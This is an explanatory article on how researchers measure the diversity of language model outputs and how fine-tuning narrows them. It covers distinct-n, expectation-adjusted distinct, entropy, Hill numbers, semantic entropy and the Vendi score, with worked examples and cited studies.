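# Measuring output diversity in language models and what low diversity reveals about their training

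## Answer distributions and what fine-tuning does to them

The output diversity of a language model is how much its replies differ when it receives the same prompt many times. Developers build an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude by first training a model to predict text, using a very large collection of it (pretraining), and then training it further to answer requests well (fine-tuning, also called post-training). Researchers have reported for several years that fine-tuned models give less varied replies than the models they started from. This loss of variety, whatever its cause, is commonly called mode collapse, after the mode, the most frequent value in a set of data.

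*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to "Name a tree" in one word, eight times each, and 95% of the answers were oak. In an older survey of American undergraduates, 31% named oak first. The comparison is loose because the students were listing as many trees as they could, but the gap is very wide.

Any tree is a correct answer here, so a preference for correct answers cannot explain why the model favors oak over maple. Fine-tuning may have lowered the probability of the other trees or raised that of oak, or oak may already have been far ahead when pretraining ended. The 95% figure is consistent with all three explanations.

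### From probabilities to replies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. In sampling, the procedure picks at random according to these probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

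Temperature is a setting, T, that reshapes these probabilities before the draw. The decoder raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model gives apple 0.7, mango 0.2 and fig 0.1, each of them a single token. Temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they sharpen to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at 2 they flatten to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, but their order stays the same. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. This limit is greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Ten greedy runs of this model would all give apple, which shows that apple is the most likely answer but not how likely it is. Many experimenters also use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

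Diversity scores depend on these settings. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled at temperature 1. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, which would make the same model look less diverse. Experimenters may not control the temperature of commercial models. When Parikh repeated the one-word prompts and requested temperature 0, 47 of the 105 models showed the same spread of answers as before, which suggests that their hosts had ignored the request.

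Raising the temperature does not fix a model's low diversity either. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried other temperatures on a model that kept giving its invented characters the same few names, and the quality of its output fell sharply.

### The answer distribution

The object to measure is the answer distribution, which is a model's probability of giving each possible answer to one prompt. Replies with the same meaning count as one answer, so "Apple", "apple." and "An apple" are counted together. Deciding which replies mean the same thing can be fiddly even for single words. Parikh reduced each reply to its last word, merged plurals with singulars, and kept a hand-checked table of variants so that "t-rex" and "tyrannosaurus" would count together. There is no such table for a story or a piece of advice, so researchers need some other way to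 judge whether two replies are the same.

Experimenters usually don't see the distribution directly, so they estimate it from a sample. Here are two invented samples of ten replies to the prompt "Name a fruit", small enough to score by hand.

| | apple | mango | fig | plum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set X | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Set Y | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Set Y has one more kind of fruit than set X, and the most common fruit has the same share in both. But with only ten draws, seven apples are compatible with a true probability anywhere between about 0.35 and 0.93 (a 95% confidence interval), and one model could easily produce both sets. The two sets show how a score works, but comparing two models takes many more draws or many more prompts.

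Researchers use "diversity" to refer to more than one measurement. Kirk and colleagues measured per-input diversity, the diversity among one model's replies to one prompt, by drawing 16 replies to each of 500 prompts, scoring each group of 16, and averaging the scores. They measured across-input diversity by taking the first reply to each prompt and scoring those 500 replies together as one set. A model that always answers "oak" when asked for a tree and "apple" when asked for a fruit has no per-input diversity but may have high across-input diversity. Opening every reply with the same sentence, whatever the prompt, lowers a model's across-input diversity.

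Diversity can also be measured between models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models for a metaphor about time 50 times. They reported that the replies fell into two visible clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Other researchers dispute that finding.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined those replies in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that they do not form two clusters. They also objected to using the similarity of replies to unrelated prompts as the baseline, because any two answers to the same question will resemble each other more than that. Some excess similarity remained under their stricter comparison, and they left open whether the larger effect is real. Below, similarity between models serves mainly as a baseline for the similarity of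 a single model's replies.

### Base model, SFT, DPO and RL

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned. It has learned to continue many kinds of text, so given the prompt "Name a tree", it may name one or write more quiz questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example replies, token by token. If the examples contain only one reply to a prompt, training loss is lowest when the model gives that reply a probability of 100%. If the reply is "apple" in 70% of the examples for a prompt and "mango" in the other 30%, loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those percentages.

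Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before DPO.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes replies, a scorer scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a program that checks a mathematical answer, or a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. Training with human preferences in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

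Developers often run the stages in that order. Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage. Its Think line went through SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then RL on about 105,000 prompts. The stage that narrows a model's outputs most depends on the training data.

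SFT and RL can each narrow a model's answers, but in different ways. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares moderate with excessive SFT on the same task. The overtrained model put nearly all its probability on a single next token, while the moderately trained one left some for the alternatives. In RL, the narrowing can come from the objective. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that a model that maximises reward alone loses nothing by putting all its probability on one reply, even when several others would earn the same reward. For example, if oak and maple are equally good answers, a model that always answers oak earns as much reward as one that gives both.

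For this reason, many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty's effect is easiest to see in odds.

### Odds and log-odds

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of all other answers. In both fruit samples, the odds of apple are 7 to 3, or about 2.33. Odds can also compare two answers and ignore the rest. The odds of apple against mango are 7 to 2, or 3.5, in set X and 7 to 1 in set Y. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so for apple against mango they are about 1.25 in set X and 1.95 in set Y. Even odds have log-odds of zero, and doubling the odds always adds about 0.69 to the log-odds.

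The probabilities of a model's possible answers must sum to one, so when fine-tuning makes one answer more likely, at least one other must become less likely, even if training never targeted it. Suppose a model answers "apple" with probability 0.5, "mango" with 0.3 and "fig" with 0.2, and fine-tuning raises apple to 0.7 while the other two shrink in proportion. Mango falls to 0.18 and fig to 0.12, but the odds of mango against fig stay at 1.5. Comparing the odds makes it clear that mango and fig lost probability to apple but not to each other, which is less obvious from the probabilities alone.

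With the penalty in place, the best possible model has a known form, which Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use to explain how training amplifies small preferences. It multiplies the starting probability of each reply by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescales. For any two replies a and b, the rescaling cancels:

new odds of a against b = old odds × exp((reward of a − reward of b) / β)

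Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.05. Suppose apple starts at odds of 2 to 1 against mango and the reward model scores it 0.1 higher. The odds then grow by a factor of exp(0.1/0.05), about 7.4, to nearly 15 to 1. If those were the only two answers, apple's probability would rise from 67% to 94%. With equal rewards, the odds would stay at 2 to 1.

The formula describes an optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. It also doesn't cover RL without a penalty, which is how the Olmo 3 developers trained Think. Still, it shows why the final odds alone can't tell us how much training changed them. Odds of about 15 to 1 can result from training that multiplied 2 to 1 by 7.4, or from training that left 15 to 1 unchanged. Changing the temperature can also look like the effect of training, because temperature divides the log-odds between any two tokens by T. Halving it turns 2 to 1 into 4 to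 1 without changing the model.

### Why narrow answers matter, and what might cause them

Low diversity limits creative work. When Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for random characters, more than 10% of them were named Astrid. The stakes are higher on contested questions, where Dierking and colleagues warn that a slight majority among the people who grade replies can become a strong preference for the majority's view. Low diversity also weakens repeated sampling, where a user draws many answers to a hard problem and takes the most common one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that a vote over 16 samples improved the Olmo 3 base model by 24% and Think by only 0.4%, but Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to gain. Their algebra problems allow a fairer comparison between two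 models that were each right about 49% of the time. Voting improved the model with twice the diversity among its correct answers by 15%, and the other by 7%.

A narrow answer distribution could have several causes. The most likely answer may already have been the most likely in the base model. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue for this explanation in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. In their experiments, SFT data could reveal or amplify a convergence on certain answers but could not introduce it, and prompting alone made base models converge much as fine-tuned ones do. Fine-tuning may also raise the odds of the most likely answer against all the alternatives, for instance because the example replies often contain it. Or it may lower the odds of particular alternatives, for instance if they often appear among the rejected replies. Some of the lost diversity may also have been mistakes that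 few users would want back, such as answering "rose" when asked for a tree.

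## Distinct-n and other counts of wording

Counting how much of the wording repeats is one way to measure how narrow a model's answers are. The most widely used count, distinct-n, predates the assistants it is now used on. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* because dialogue models of the time replied "I don't know" to almost anything. When they trained a model on film subtitles, four stock sentences, among them "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its replies. Only 0.45% of the sentences in the training data contained "I don't know".

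The decoder was searching for the most probable reply, and a bland sentence that fits every message can beat specific ones that each fit only a few. Li and colleagues therefore changed what the decoder searched for. They took the log probability of a reply given the message and subtracted a share of its log probability without any message, which penalised replies that would be likely anywhere. They then needed a way to show that the replies had become more varied, and used this ratio:

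distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences / number of all n-word sequences

The three replies "I don't know", "I don't know" and "Get out of here" contain ten words, seven of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.7. They contain seven two-word sequences, five of them different, so distinct-2 is about 0.71. Three copies of "I don't know" would score 0.33 on both measures. Li and colleagues divided by the number of words for both measures, which would make the first distinct-2 score 0.5, but later researchers mostly divide by the number of sequences, as here.

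The published scores are much smaller than these. On film dialogue, the new search raised distinct-1 from 0.0056 to 0.0184. The scores are low because Li and colleagues pooled the replies to about 2,000 different messages, and words like "you" and "the" recur constantly in a pool that large. They were measuring across-input diversity, whereas most of the researchers discussed below pool many replies to a single prompt. The two kinds of score aren't comparable.

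The 2015 results already showed two reasons to be cautious about distinct-n. On Twitter conversations, an older system built on machine translation had the highest distinct-1 (0.101), but human judges preferred the replies from a second version of the new search, which scored 0.051. That version drew up a list of likely replies and re-ranked it, favoring replies from which the original message could be predicted. Li and colleagues also tried penalizing overlapping words, which produced "I haven't a clue" alongside "I don't know", two replies with different wording but the same meaning.

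### One answer in many words

The second warning is more serious for anyone counting answers. Here are two invented sets of replies to a request for a fruit recommendation.

| Replies | Different answers | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Try an apple." "Apples are hard to beat." "I'd go for an apple." "My pick would be apples." | 1 | 15/18 = 0.83 | 13/14 = 0.93 |
| "Try an apple." "Try a mango." "Try a fig." "Try a plum." | 4 | 7/12 = 0.58 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

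The set that recommends only apples scores higher on both measures. Distinct-1 even treats "apple" and "apples" as different words. In the second set the fruit changes every time, but repeating "try" and "a" lowers the score.

Another common score, self-BLEU, adapts BLEU, a machine translation measure of how many of a translation's word sequences also occur in reference translations. To compute self-BLEU, an experimenter treats each reply in turn as the translation and all the other replies as references, then averages the results. A high score means low diversity. The full score combines sequences of several lengths, but a simplified version that uses only two-word sequences gives about 0.19 for the apple set and 0.38 for the four fruits, so the apple set again looks more diverse. Self-BLEU is also slow on large sets, because every reply must be compared with every other, and doubling the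 number of replies roughly quadruples the work.

### Why longer texts score lower

Every extra word adds one to the denominator of distinct-1, but adds to the numerator only if it hasn't appeared before. The more a model writes, the more often it has to reuse words, so distinct-1 tends to fall with length. Decades ago, psychologists who used the same ratio to study children's speech found that it fell as a child talked more.

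Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, isolated the effect of sentence length on distinct-1. They drew artificial sentences of increasing length from a fixed set of word probabilities, 2,000 sentences at a time. Distinct-1 fell sharply as the sentences got longer, and it did the same on real film subtitles. Li and colleagues had divided by the total number of words to avoid favoring long sentences, but the division penalized them.

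The remedy that Liu and colleagues proposed, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), replaces the total number of words with the number of different words one would expect in a text of that length. Suppose a vocabulary has V words, all equally likely. The chance that one draw misses a particular word is (V − 1)/V, and the chance that C draws all miss it is ((V − 1)/V)^C. The word therefore turns up at least once with probability 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C, and adding this up over all V words gives the expected number of different words. With N for the number actually found:

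EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

A text of ten words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100 contains 9.6 different words on average, and a text of 200 words contains 86.6. Distinct-1 would be about 0.96 for the short text and 0.43 for the long one, although both come from the same source. EAD would be about 1 for both.

Words are far from equally likely, so real text always contains fewer different words than the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues assumed that this shortfall stays roughly proportional as texts get longer. That seemed to hold for film subtitles, but on Twitter data EAD still declined with length. They advise checking the relationship on the training data before using the score.

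They also compared both scores with human ratings of ten dialogue systems on two datasets. With EAD, the linear correlation with the ratings improved only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.70 on one dataset and from 0.56 to 0.60 on the other. The rank correlation on the first dataset improved more, from 0.42 to 0.62. Two of the systems had the same distinct-1, but one wrote replies averaging 9.9 words and the other 8.7. Both EAD and the human raters scored the system with longer replies higher. Ten systems are a small sample, though, and these correlations are little evidence of how well either score would work on a modern assistant.

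The adjustment also barely changes the scores of small sets. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which Liu and colleagues used in their simulation, EAD is less than 2% higher than distinct-1 for a text of 1,000 tokens and 3.4 times as high for a text of 100,000. A dozen short replies to one prompt are near the low end of that range, where common words already repeat but the formula allows for almost no repetition. For such sets it is safer to compare replies of similar length. EAD also adjusts only for length, so the four apple recommendations still score 0.83.

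### Counting replies and counting answers

The two samples of ten fruit names from the previous section have a distinct-1 of 0.3 (set X) and 0.4 (set Y). Each reply is a single word, so the number of different words is also the number of different answers, three in set X and four in set Y. Distinct-n counts answers directly only when replies are single words.

Distinct-1 stops working as soon as the model adds a polite phrase to its answers. If every reply in set X were phrased like "I'd suggest an apple" or "I'd suggest a mango", the sample would have 40 words, seven of them different, and distinct-1 would drop from 0.3 to about 0.18. Set Y would drop from 0.4 to 0.2, even though neither model would have changed which fruits it names.

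Some researchers count whole replies instead. *Condition-Transforming Variational AutoEncoder for Conversation Response Generation* (2019) reports the share of unique replies alongside distinct-1 and distinct-2. Two older models scored higher than the paper's new model on distinct-n, especially distinct-2, but the share of unique replies was nearly the same for all three. The older models were also the least fluent, and the paper suggests that clumsy writing may have raised their surface diversity. Counting unique replies removes the effect of shared words, but it still treats "Try an apple" and "I'd go for an apple" as two replies, so counting distinct answers requires someone to decide which replies mean the same thing.

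Answer counts are comparable only between samples of the same size, because even a correct count depends heavily on the number of draws. If a model names figs 10% of the time, a sample of ten draws will contain no figs about 35% of the time. Dividing the count by the number of draws introduces another problem, because the score tends to fall as the sample grows, just as distinct-n tends to fall as text gets longer. A model that names only three fruits can score 0.3 on ten draws but no more than 0.03 on a hundred.

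### Tests of form against content

Testing whether wording scores track meaning requires sets of responses in which wording and meaning vary separately. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, collected such sets from crowdsourced writers. Each writer saw a context and wrote a set of responses to it. Some had to make the responses differ in content and others had to keep the content similar, but all were encouraged to vary their words and phrases. Every set should then have high diversity of form, and the two groups should differ only in content diversity. A score that only counts wording should therefore barely distinguish them.

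Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) summarise the outcome in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* as a notable disparity between automatic scores and human judgment. However, people found it hard to rate the diversity of sets with more than ten sentences.

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) compares scores based on wording with scores based on content, using sentences about everyday situations. The two kinds of score agreed closely on one dataset, but in general their agreement was low. The wording scores did well on good sentences, but on bad ones their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases below 40%, while the content scores stayed accurate. This is a problem when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, because the base model's text is usually worse.

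Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, found that wording scores carry some information about the breadth of a model's ideas, but less than scores based on meaning. Three annotators compared models on 50 problems that call for unconventional uses of household objects, and chose the model with the greater breadth of ideas. Tan and colleagues then measured each score's agreement with these choices using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Distinct-1 reached 0.37, self-BLEU 0.35 and distinct-2 0.34. A score based on similarity of meaning reached 0.49, and one that first groups replies by meaning reached 0.56, which is still far from perfect agreement.

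Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues (2024) examined how far existing scores overlap in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*. They found that the compression ratio, which is how much a text shrinks when an ordinary file compressor removes its repetitions, captures much the same information as slower comparisons of word sequences. They recommend reporting it with self-BLEU and a count of long repeated phrases, because the three correlate only weakly with one another. Together, the three scores describe repetition well, but they would still miss a model giving the same answer in different words each time.

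### Where wording and meaning diverge

In the clearest recent example, Karouzos and colleagues scored the Olmo 3 models with both EAD and an embedding-based score, which converts each reply into a vector meant to represent its meaning and averages the distances between pairs. On WritingPrompts, a set of story prompts, EAD more than tripled, from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the fine-tuned Think model, while the embedding-based score fell by more than half, from 0.54 to 0.20. The two scores would therefore lead a researcher to opposite conclusions about how fine-tuning changed the diversity of the stories.

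| Task | EAD, base | EAD, Think | Embedding-based, base | Embedding-based, Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| PRISM (contested questions) | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The scores also diverge on PRISM, but both fall on news summaries and school mathematics. They can also diverge in the opposite direction, as they did during Think's RL stage, when EAD on the news summaries dropped from 0.63 to 0.59 while the embedding-based score rose from 0.06 to 0.09.

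Karouzos and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models use varied vocabulary and phrasing to express the same content. That fits the fall in the embedding-based score, but some of the rise in EAD may instead come from less repetition within each story. Distinct-n and EAD pool the words from all the replies, so repetition within one story lowers the score just as similarity between stories does. Base models tend to get stuck in loops, particularly at low temperatures, and the experiment used a temperature of 0.6 and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per reply. Repetition in many of the stories could explain why the base model scored 0.23, far below its 0.67 on short summaries. Fine-tuning may then have raised EAD largely by reducing that repetition. Under either explanation, the rise in EAD is not evidence that Think tells a wider range of stories.

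Fortier and colleagues found much better agreement between the two kinds of score. They drew 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended prompts from four fine-tuned models, after each stage of training, and checked whether the prompts with the most repeated wording also had the replies most similar in meaning. They mostly did when wording was measured by distinct-1, with a median rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.78 depending on the model. The correlation was lower for distinct-2 (0.33 to 0.59) and self-BLEU (0.19 to 0.40). Replies also became more alike during fine-tuning by both kinds of score. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, average similarity of meaning rose from 0.79 after SFT to 0.83 at the end, and the share of repeated words (one minus distinct-1) rose from 0.79 to 0.82.

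The metaphors for time show why single words did better than phrases. Sample replies from different stages of that model share "river", "carving" and "memory" but have few phrases in common after the opening. Replies that repeat an idea tend to reuse its vocabulary, even when their sentences differ.

The two studies used the scores for different comparisons. Fortier and colleagues mostly compared prompts within one model, whose style stays fairly constant, and left base models out of that comparison. The large gaps in the table come from comparing a base model with a fine-tuned one, whose styles differ a great deal. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because between the SFT and final versions of Think, both fine-tuned, EAD on WritingPrompts rose from 0.73 to 0.80 while the embedding-based score fell from 0.24 to 0.20. Length may also account for part of the agreement, because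 plain distinct-1 doesn't adjust for it and prompts that call for long replies will show more repeated words whatever the replies mean.

### What a low or high distinct-n shows about answers

A high distinct-n means that little of the wording repeats. When the replies are single words, it also means that the model gave many different answers. But replies in full sentences can score high even if they all give the same answer, as the apple recommendations show.

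A low distinct-n means that much of the wording repeats, but repeated answers are only one possible reason. The model may also use the same opening every time, write long replies, loop within a single reply, or draw on a small vocabulary. For example, a hundred different three-digit numbers, written digit by digit, contain 300 tokens but only ten different ones, so their distinct-1 is 0.03 even though no two answers are the same. Before concluding from a low score that a model gives few different answers, an experimenter has to rule out these other causes, for instance by comparing replies of equal length and removing the standard wording around each answer.

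Unlike distinct-n, the number of different whole replies in a sample puts an upper limit on the number of different answers, because identical replies to the same prompt almost always mean the same thing. If a hundred replies contain only three different texts, the model gave at most three different answers.

None of these counts reflects how often each answer appears. Set X, with seven apples, two mangoes and a fig, scores 0.3. A sample with four apples, three mangoes and three figs also scores 0.3, although its top answer is much less common.

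## Entropy and the effective number of answers

Entropy depends on how often each answer appears as well as on how many different answers there are. The calculation starts with the surprisal of a single answer, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. With logarithms to base 2, surprisal is in bits. An answer with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, an answer with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and an answer that the model always gives has 0. Shannon entropy is the average surprisal, with each answer weighted by its probability p:

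H = sum over all answers of p × log2(1/p)

In fruit set X, apple contributes 0.7 × 0.515 = 0.360 bits, mango 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.464 and fig 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332, for a total of about 1.16. In set Y, apple again contributes 0.360, while mango, fig and plum contribute 0.332 each, for a total of about 1.36. Apple takes 70% of both sets but contributes less than a third of the entropy of either. The difference between the totals comes entirely from the other 30%, which is split between two fruits in set X and three in set Y.

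Bits are hard to picture, so researchers often convert entropy into an effective number of answers by raising 2 to the power H. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits and an effective number of 4. Set X has an effective number of about 2.2 and set Y about 2.6. With natural logarithms, which many papers use, set X has an entropy of 0.80, and raising e to that power gives the same 2.2. The sample of four apples, three mangoes and three figs, which had the same distinct-1 as set X, has an effective number of almost 3.

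### Hill numbers

Ecologists have the same problem when they summarise how a population divides among species. They often use a family of effective numbers called Hill numbers, after the ecologist Mark Hill. A setting q, the order, determines how much weight the common species receive, or here the common answers:

effective number of order q = (sum of p^q)^(1/(1 − q))

At order 0, each answer that occurs adds 1 to the sum, so the result is the number of distinct answers. The formula is undefined at order 1, where the exponent requires dividing by zero, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches the exponential of entropy. At order 2, the sum is the probability that two independent samples give the same answer, and the effective number is its inverse. As q grows without limit, the most common answer dominates the sum, and the effective number approaches one divided by the first-choice frequency.

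| Answer shares | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set X: 70%, 20%, 10% | 3 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Set Y: 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 4 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 3 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 70%, and thirty answers at 1% each | 31 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The last row shows that higher orders give rare answers less weight. The first choice is 70 times as likely as each rare answer, but squaring the probabilities makes its term 4,900 times as large. The thirty rare answers raise the count from 1 to 31 but barely affect the order-2 number. The best order depends on the purpose. A novelist looking for unusual names may care about the count, while someone worried that every user will get the same advice may care more about order 2 or infinity.

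Distributions with different shapes can also have similar effective numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each reply compared time to. Among the 617 replies that used only one metaphor each, 85% compared time to a river, and the rest were spread over several less common comparisons. The effective number (order 1) was 1.86, close to the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore read the effective number together with the share of the top answer.

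### Tokens, whole replies and meanings

So far each reply has been one word. With longer replies, an experimenter can compute the entropy of the next token, the whole reply or its meaning, and the three can give completely different results. Suppose model A always recommends an apple but picks at random among the four wordings from the previous section, such as "Apples are hard to beat." Model B always writes "Try a" or "Try an" followed by one of four fruits, picked at random.

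| | First word | Whole reply | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: one fruit, four wordings | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Model B: four fruits, one wording | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Only the entropy of meanings describes the answer distribution. The entropy of the first word ranks the models in the wrong order, and the entropy of the whole reply doesn't distinguish between them.

An experimenter who can read a model's probabilities can compute next-token entropy exactly at any position, without sampling many replies. The entropy of a whole reply is the sum of its next-token entropies, averaged over the replies the model might write, so it usually grows with length. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of that effect.

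Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, take the exponential of this per-token entropy and call it the branching factor. They present it as a new name for a known quantity. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis with a chapter on the same work, describes it as the effective number of plausible next steps. Yang and Holtzman found that fine-tuning typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five over the whole reply. At the first positions it could fall by a factor of ten, from 12 to 1.2, which corresponds to a drop in entropy from about 3.6 bits to 0.3.

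Early tokens often settle the subject and format of a reply, so a fall in the branching factor there could remove many answers at once. Small differences in the branching factor also compound over the length of a reply. The effective number of ten-token replies is 2^10, or about 1,000, at a branching factor of 2, but only about 6 at 1.2. For replies of 100 tokens, a branching factor of 1.2 still gives an effective number of about 80 million. A fine-tuned model can therefore have a low branching factor and still almost never write the same long reply twice.

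Like the entropy of whole replies, the branching factor does not distinguish branches that lead to a different answer from branches that only change the phrasing. Yang and Holtzman argue that fine-tuning steers the model onto low-entropy paths that already existed in the base model, and they test this by giving base models the opening words of replies from fine-tuned models.

### Semantic entropy

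*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn et al., 2023) proposes a way to automate deciding which replies mean the same thing. Semantic entropy is the resulting measure of the entropy of meanings.

Researchers can compute entropy over groups of replies that mean the same thing. They first sample several replies to one prompt. They then use a model trained to judge entailment, which is whether one statement follows from another, and put two replies in the same group if each entails the other. Entailment has to hold in both directions because "Try a green apple" entails "Try an apple" but not the reverse. Finally, they add up the probabilities of the replies in each group and compute the entropy from these totals.

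Suppose the sample contains "Try an apple", "I'd go for an apple" and "Try a mango", with probabilities 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. These probabilities add up to 0.20 because the model could have written many other replies, so the experimenter rescales them to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy of the three wordings is 1.5 bits. Grouping the apple replies leaves two meanings with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.81 bits. If a commercial model's probabilities aren't available, the experimenter can use each group's share of the sample instead.

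Kuhn and colleagues used semantic entropy to measure how uncertain a model was, and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) later used it to detect invented answers. If a question has one right answer and the model keeps giving different answers, it is probably guessing. Tan and colleagues argue that in open-ended tasks, the same spread may instead reflect the range of ideas a model can produce. Of the scores they tested, semantic entropy agreed best with their human annotators. It rose with temperature, as expected, but not reliably with model size. Across Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters, it stayed about the same or sometimes fell.

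The entropy depends on how finely one divides the answers, which is a matter of judgment. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the metaphors about time, and a later review merged "scroll" with "book" but kept "ocean" apart from "tide". The river replies counted as one answer, although they made 49 different points about time, with an effective number of about 15. Counting those points as separate answers would raise the entropy.

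Some replies also don't belong to a single group, as *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) acknowledges. In the metaphor data, 132 of the 750 replies offered several metaphors to choose from. Counting every metaphor in every reply raises the effective number from 1.86 to 6.23. Most of these 132 replies came from a few models, so the higher number partly reflects those models' tendency to list options.

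### The Vendi score and embedding distance

Other scores use degrees of similarity between replies instead of sorting them into groups. Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score (2023) starts with a table of the similarity between every pair of N replies, where each reply has a similarity of 1 to itself. Dividing the table by N makes its N eigenvalues add up to one. Each eigenvalue describes how much of the set lies along one independent direction, and the Vendi score is the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy. It ranges from 1, when all the replies are identical, to N, when every two replies have a similarity of 0.

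If similarity is 1 for the same fruit and 0 for different fruits, the eigenvalues for set X are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and seven zeros, and the Vendi score is again 2.2. Partial similarity between different answers lowers the score. Two replies with a similarity of 0.7 have eigenvalues of 0.85 and 0.15, so they count as about 1.5 answers. Ten replies that all have a similarity of 0.7 to one another score only 3.2, even if a human reader would say they express ten different ideas.

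Experimenters can choose any suitable measure of similarity. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) computed one version of the score from word sequences and another from embeddings. They had five pairs of base and fine-tuned models write 50 stories for each of 53 prompts. To keep the base models on task, they supplied the first 20 tokens of a human story each time. Fine-tuning lowered both versions in all five pairs.

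The word-sequence version of the Vendi score fell, whereas Karouzos and colleagues found that EAD rose on story prompts. The models and settings differed, but the two metrics also treat repetition differently. Loops within a story lower EAD, but the Vendi score compares whole stories, so two stories that loop on different phrases can still count as very different. This fits the suspicion that fewer loops explain much of the rise in EAD.

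A simpler and more common score is the mean pairwise embedding distance, which Karouzos and colleagues used alongside EAD. It is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of reply vectors, where similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The score is closely related to order 2, because if similarity could only be 1 or 0, the average similarity over all pairs, including each reply with itself, would be the chance that two draws match.

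Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a set with one dominant metaphor and a few very different ones can have the same mean pairwise similarity as a set of mild rephrasings. They also compared metaphors about time with metaphors about eleven other topics. Time was the least diverse of the twelve by mean pairwise distance within each model. But it was among the most diverse by effective rank, which applies the exponential of entropy to the directions in which embeddings spread around their average, because the little variation it had was spread across many directions.

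Embeddings also respond to style. In a pilot for the one-word study, Parikh scored free-form answers by embedding distance, and ernie-4.5 scored as the most unusual, mostly because of its wordiness and formatting. When limited to one word, it gave more conventional answers than most of the other models. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The effective rank of the pooled replies nearly tripled, from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance.

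### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

The largest claims about similarity between models are based on embeddings. Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended prompts from a collection of real user requests and sampled 50 replies to each prompt from every model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to one prompt was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For comparison, replies to unrelated prompts had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

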